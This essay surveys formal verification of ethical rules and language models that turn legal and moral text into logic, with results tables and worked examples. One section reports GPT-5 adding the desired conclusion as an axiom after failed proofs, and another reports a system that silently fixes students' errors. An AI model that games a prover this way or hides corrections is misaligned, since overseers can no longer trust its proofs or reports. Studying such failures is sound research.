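Drechsler and Plump want ethical verification to shape an AI system throughout its development. Their proposal, Formal Raising, builds on the idea that a language model should learn values alongside its other capabilities from the start of training. A separate reasoner evaluates possible actions against ranked properties such as protecting life, telling the truth and respecting privacy. Developers could turn its verdicts into training examples, build the properties into the training objective, or filter the model's actions before it carries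 them out. Cases where the ranking doesn't decide between two actions would go to a human teacher or lead to new properties.

So far only the reasoner exists, a short C program that compares actions someone has already labelled. In one example, an attacker asks where a person is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, but lying would violate truthfulness. Because life has the higher priority, the program chooses the lie without needing a special exception for lies that save lives, and it still records the lie as a violation.

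The program ranks some properties, called strict rules, above everything else. In the example settings, non-discrimination is strict and protection of life is not. Drechsler and Plump illustrate this with a discriminatory action that avoids a minor inconvenience, but the same code would also reject that action if it were the only way to prevent somebody's death. The settings are only illustrative, and changing them takes one line. A model checker could find the problem quickly if somebody used it to check whether the program ever lets a person die when it could prevent the death.

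The guarantees would depend on how a system uses the reasoner's verdicts. A filter can block every action the reasoner rejects, provided the labels are right and an acceptable alternative exists. A model trained on the verdicts may still break the rules in a situation unlike its training examples. Drechsler and Plump accept that keeping strict rules strict during training remains a challenge.

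## Language models that write the formal specification

People wrote most of the formulas in the preceding cases by hand, which is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, pass on anecdotal reports that an experienced coder formalises only four or five pages of law a day, with serious concerns about burnout. A language model can write the first draft instead, and a prover can check it in a loop:

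1. The language model translates the premises, an explanation and the conclusion from English into formulas.
2. Software checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict each other.
3. A prover tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If it fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, and the loop starts again.

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) ran this loop with four logics in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, using Isabelle/HOL as the prover and allowing up to three rounds of revision. NLI (natural language inference) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another.

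### A confused patient

In one of their examples, a patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. The premises add that you should respect other people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but the patient isn't competent, so the refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision. The only remaining reason is the benefit to the patient, which favours treatment.

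Let g stand for "you give the treatment", b for "the treatment would save the patient's life", r for "the patient refuses" and n for "the refusal is not autonomous". In Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic, GPT-4o turned both reasons into conditional duties, which in simplified form are O(g/b) and O(¬g/r). The proof failed because no premise linked the patient's incompetence to a duty to treat. GPT-4o then added a sentence to the explanation: when a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence. It translated this as another conditional duty:

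O(g/n)

In this logic, a conditional duty becomes an unconditional one if its condition is settled and it is still open whether the agent will comply. The prover therefore derived the duty to give the treatment, and the example counted as a success.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't follow the English argument. Nothing in O(g/n) expresses precedence. The duty follows from O(g/n) and n alone, so the two original reasons are unnecessary. The reason against treatment also still applies. If its condition is that the patient refuses, as in O(¬g/r), the same steps prove that you ought not to give the treatment. The consistency check would not detect this, because Carmo and Jones's logic allows conflicting duties.

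None of the other three logics produced a valid explanation for this example. In first-order logic, "is a reason for" became a predicate, and in SDL the whole statement "the benefit is a reason to treat" became a single letter. The System E version began with a conditional duty, but the revisions replaced it with a letter too. A letter or predicate for a reason has no connection with "ought" unless another premise supplies one.

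### Four logics compared

The researchers wrote BENR, a dataset of 103 arguments, partly by adapting examples from other datasets. They ran every argument through each logic with GPT-4o and with a model they call DeepSeek-V1. The first figure in each cell is for DeepSeek and the second is for GPT-4o.

| Logic | Arguments proved | Average revisions | Average seconds | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
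| First-order logic | 42.7% / 39.8% | 0.91 / 0.83 | 109 / 104 | 3.9% / 2.9% |
| SDL | 76.7% / 77.7% | 0.43 / 0.60 | 65 / 59 | 7.8% / 1.9% |
| System E | 60.2% / 51.5% | 0.60 / 0.64 | 69 / 65 | 16.5% / 12.6% |
| Carmo and Jones | 61.2% / 74.8% | 0.65 / 0.71 | 60 / 50 | 19.4% / 5.8% |

The only measure of computational effort is solving time, averaged over successful runs. Failed runs are excluded even if they go through all three revisions, so the table probably understates the effort required for first-order logic, which failed most often.

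The overall percentages hide large differences between types of argument. These are the numbers proved with GPT-4o:

| Type of argument | Total | First-order | SDL | System E | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Common sense | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Default assumptions | 17 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Obligation, permission, necessity | 24 | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
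| Bioethics | 47 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |

First-order logic did best on common sense, although there were only ten arguments and it led system E by two proofs. First-order logic's deficit comes almost entirely from the last two rows. In bioethics, only three proofs separate SDL from Carmo and Jones's logic, and SDL was ahead by one with DeepSeek, so the study doesn't show which of the two is better.

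These figures show how often the conclusion could be proved from the premises and the revised explanation. They don't measure accuracy, and Farjami and colleagues didn't report whether the formulas matched the English.

### Built-in norms against added axioms

Farjami and colleagues present the experiment as a comparison between norms built into a logic and norms added as axioms. In their example, if a student has a duty to hand in coursework, it follows that the student is allowed to hand it in. SDL has this inference as axiom D, while a first-order theory needs an extra premise. They conclude that built-in norms work better for normative reasoning.

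However, the experiment compared a prepared theory of "ought" with no prepared theory, so it did not compare a modal logic with a full axiomatisation. The SDL file already contained definitions of obligation and permission and an axiom that the accessibility relation is serial, all written and tested in advance. The first-order version came with no theory of norms, so the language model had to write the axioms each argument needed. All four logics also ran inside HOL, where the rules of SDL are themselves definitions and axioms. A fairer test would give the first-order version the same definitions and axiom, with worlds as individuals.

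The level of detail differed too. The SDL instructions told the model to use one letter for each action and to reuse it in every sentence about that action. The first-order instructions broke each action into an event and its participants, so "you give the treatment" would look something like this:

∃e (Giving(e) ∧ Agent(e, you) ∧ Object(e, treatment))

If one sentence is about giving a treatment and another is about treating a patient, every part of the two formulas has to be matched before a proof can use them together. In SDL, the model only has to use the same letter in both formulas. This makes proofs easier, but a letter for "you give this treatment" has no connection with the next patient. A hospital needs rules that cover patients who haven't arrived yet, and SDL without quantifiers can't state them.

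For anyone building such a loop, the result still suggests giving the language model a ready-made vocabulary for duties, especially for arguments about permission and obligation, where 22 of 24 were proved using SDL with GPT-4o. It is weak evidence about which language the final specification should use.

### When the repair adds the answer

The loop also lets a language model succeed without a good argument by adding a premise that contains the conclusion. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic problems and the interactive prover Lean. When the models wrote the formulas and the proof in one pass, they showed little sign of it and usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

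The results changed when the researchers split the task into two stages, in which the model first translated the premises and then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. The additions tended to follow failed proof attempts.

Comparing the two stages exposed the axioms GPT-5 had added. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added any. Its errors were in the translation, which this comparison can't reveal, and a second language model acting as judge missed some of them. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge accepted it.

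In the ethical loop, comparing versions would help less, because each revision is supposed to add premises. A person has to read each new premise and decide whether the original argument assumed it or whether it restates the conclusion. GPT-4o's premise O(g/n) is uncomfortably close to the conclusion.

### How often models mistranslate rules

Horner and colleagues took 22 passages on complaint handling from an Australian consumer code for telecommunications, had several language models translate them into a defeasible deontic logic, and compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. Across the main configurations, between 59% and 81% of the machine-written rules matched an expert rule in both condition and conclusion. The models recovered between 44% and 69% of the expert rules.

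The models labelled every duty, permission and prohibition correctly in this comparison, but they made errors in the conditions and the vocabulary. One passage allows a supplier to close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after following certain other clauses. An incomplete translation listed these permissions but didn't forbid the supplier to close a complaint in other cases. The models also added a condition meaning "clause 8.2.1(c) has been complied with", but nothing in their translation of that clause made the condition true, so a rule that was correct on its own could never apply. Elsewhere they used several names for the same fact, such as "resolve in 15 days" and "resolved by 15 days", which a prover treats as unrelated.

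Some of the mismatches weren't errors. The code also covers customers who ask for urgent treatment, and the comparison penalised some models for writing a rule for them that the experts had left out. But the test hardly covered the hardest part of a defeasible logic, the ranking that decides which rule wins, because the passages contained few cases of it.

Other models may mislabel norms in other texts. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small model, Mistral 7B, correctly identified the type of norm in 86.9% of 443 rules from institutional policies. Confusing "may" with "must" would be a serious error for a robot.

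In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), five language models translated clauses from confidentiality agreements, and claims about those clauses, into first-order logic. The solver Z3 then determined whether each clause implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The results were correct in 42% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%. With all five models, Z3 missed valid implications more often than it found spurious ones, usually because the formulas lacked a premise. If a system permits whatever it can't prove to be forbidden, a missed implication can lead it to permit a forbidden act.

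The same models scored higher, between 59% and 83%, when they, rather than Z3, worked out the answer from the formulas. But they sometimes reported a result that Z3 did not produce from those formulas. An answer that only looks like solver output has none of the guarantees of a proof, so the program has to run the solver.

The task was hard even for two annotators trained in formal reasoning, who disagreed on 19% of the labels, mostly about whether a claim followed from the clause or needed an unstated assumption. The researchers applied strict logical standards to 400 existing examples and found that 71 labelled as implied in the dataset needed such an assumption. For instance, a duty to use information only for the purpose of its disclosure doesn't imply a duty to use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, unless the agreement states the purpose of disclosure.

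Longer rules are harder still. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks drawn from US tax, housing and immigration law and from airline baggage policies. Models could answer directly or write a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. The best score on the hard tax calculations was 44.4%, and many of the failed programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Error rates on one body of rules are also a poor guide to error rates on another. Worked examples in the prompt raised o3's score from 18.5% to 90.8% on baggage fees but lowered it from 44.4% to 15.2% on tax.

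Language models, like human authors, have trouble formalising exceptions. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), a model translated traffic rules into Prolog and captured many "unless" clauses, but didn't consistently specify which of two conflicting rules has priority. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) found that faulty translations tended to be too permissive, for example by weighing interests against a right that the law treats as absolute.

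### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A prover misses these errors because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches its highest value at some point. Swapping "there is" and "for all" gives the statement that for every point, some point has a value at least as high, which is trivially true because each point matches itself. A program can prove this statement and report success without proving anything about a highest value.

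The same slip in a hospital code would turn "there is a nurse who must answer every alarm" into "for every alarm there is a nurse who must answer it". The second rule might let a different nurse be responsible for each alarm, with nobody in charge of the ward. Both formulas are well formed, and the consequences of each can be proved correctly.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics. Lean accepted 87.2% of one system's translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning. Feedback from Lean raised both rates, though nearly half of the additional translations that Lean accepted failed the check of meaning. Newer models seem to make fewer translation errors. A review of 54 rejected translations from two of them found only 4 mistranslations, and the judge had mostly been too strict. The error rates for norms come from older models,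 so they may be too high for current ones.

Feedback from a prover can introduce errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged 2% of the translations unfaithful when the student's step was correct, and 18% when it was incorrect. When a student's mistake produced a formula that Lean could not accept, the system often corrected the mistake without reporting it. A system that corrected a hospital's code in the same way would hide the faults that the hospital wanted to find.

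### What cheap proofs save

An old objection to full axiomatisation is that it takes too much labour, since somebody has to write axioms for causes, times, actions and values before proving anything about duties. Machine-written proofs have recently become much cheaper. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. According to the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. The model that found them then wrote a Lean proof of each.

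The October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, was much larger. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the computing time covers finding the results, not translating them into Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

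Even if proofs cost as little as OpenAI reports, proving was seldom the bottleneck in ethics. The proofs of Gewirth's argument and of Singh's verdict on lying were short. The fault was in a premise about the good in the first and in the definition of a well-formed maxim in the second, and a faster prover would have derived the same conclusions from them.

Mathematicians also have help that moral theorists lack. Their statements use definitions from large shared libraries, while Kim and colleagues point out that a model translating ordinary English has to build its axioms from scratch. A mistranslated theorem is also often false, so a prover may be able to refute it. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses this to detect translations that turn a valid step of reasoning into a false statement. A mistranslated norm is usually just a different norm, which a prover can't refute unless it contradicts another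 premise or produces a verdict that somebody recognises as wrong.

Making proofs easier to produce does save labour, both in proving hard results about a specification and in testing it. Parent and Benzmüller had to prove their result about endless series of better worlds by hand, and a stronger prover might have found the proof. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes a program for Isabelle/HOL that runs on consumer computers and proves some lemmas that Sledgehammer can't. When proofs take little effort, an author can also test a specification by rerunning every proof with each premise removed in turn, or by looking for unintended consequences. Such tests might have revealed both of the faults just mentioned.

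Language models can also help write the axioms. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) formalises Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God in both Isabelle/HOL and Lean, and records which premises each proof uses. Its author produced the formal versions with Claude, but checked and revised every claim. The study shows that one expert with this kind of help can now axiomatise a philosophical argument in two provers, but it does not show how many hours the help saved.

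People still have to decide what a rule means. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed in meaning on about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A language model could have written any of the three versions in minutes, and a prover could have checked the consequences of each, but someone would still have had to choose between them.
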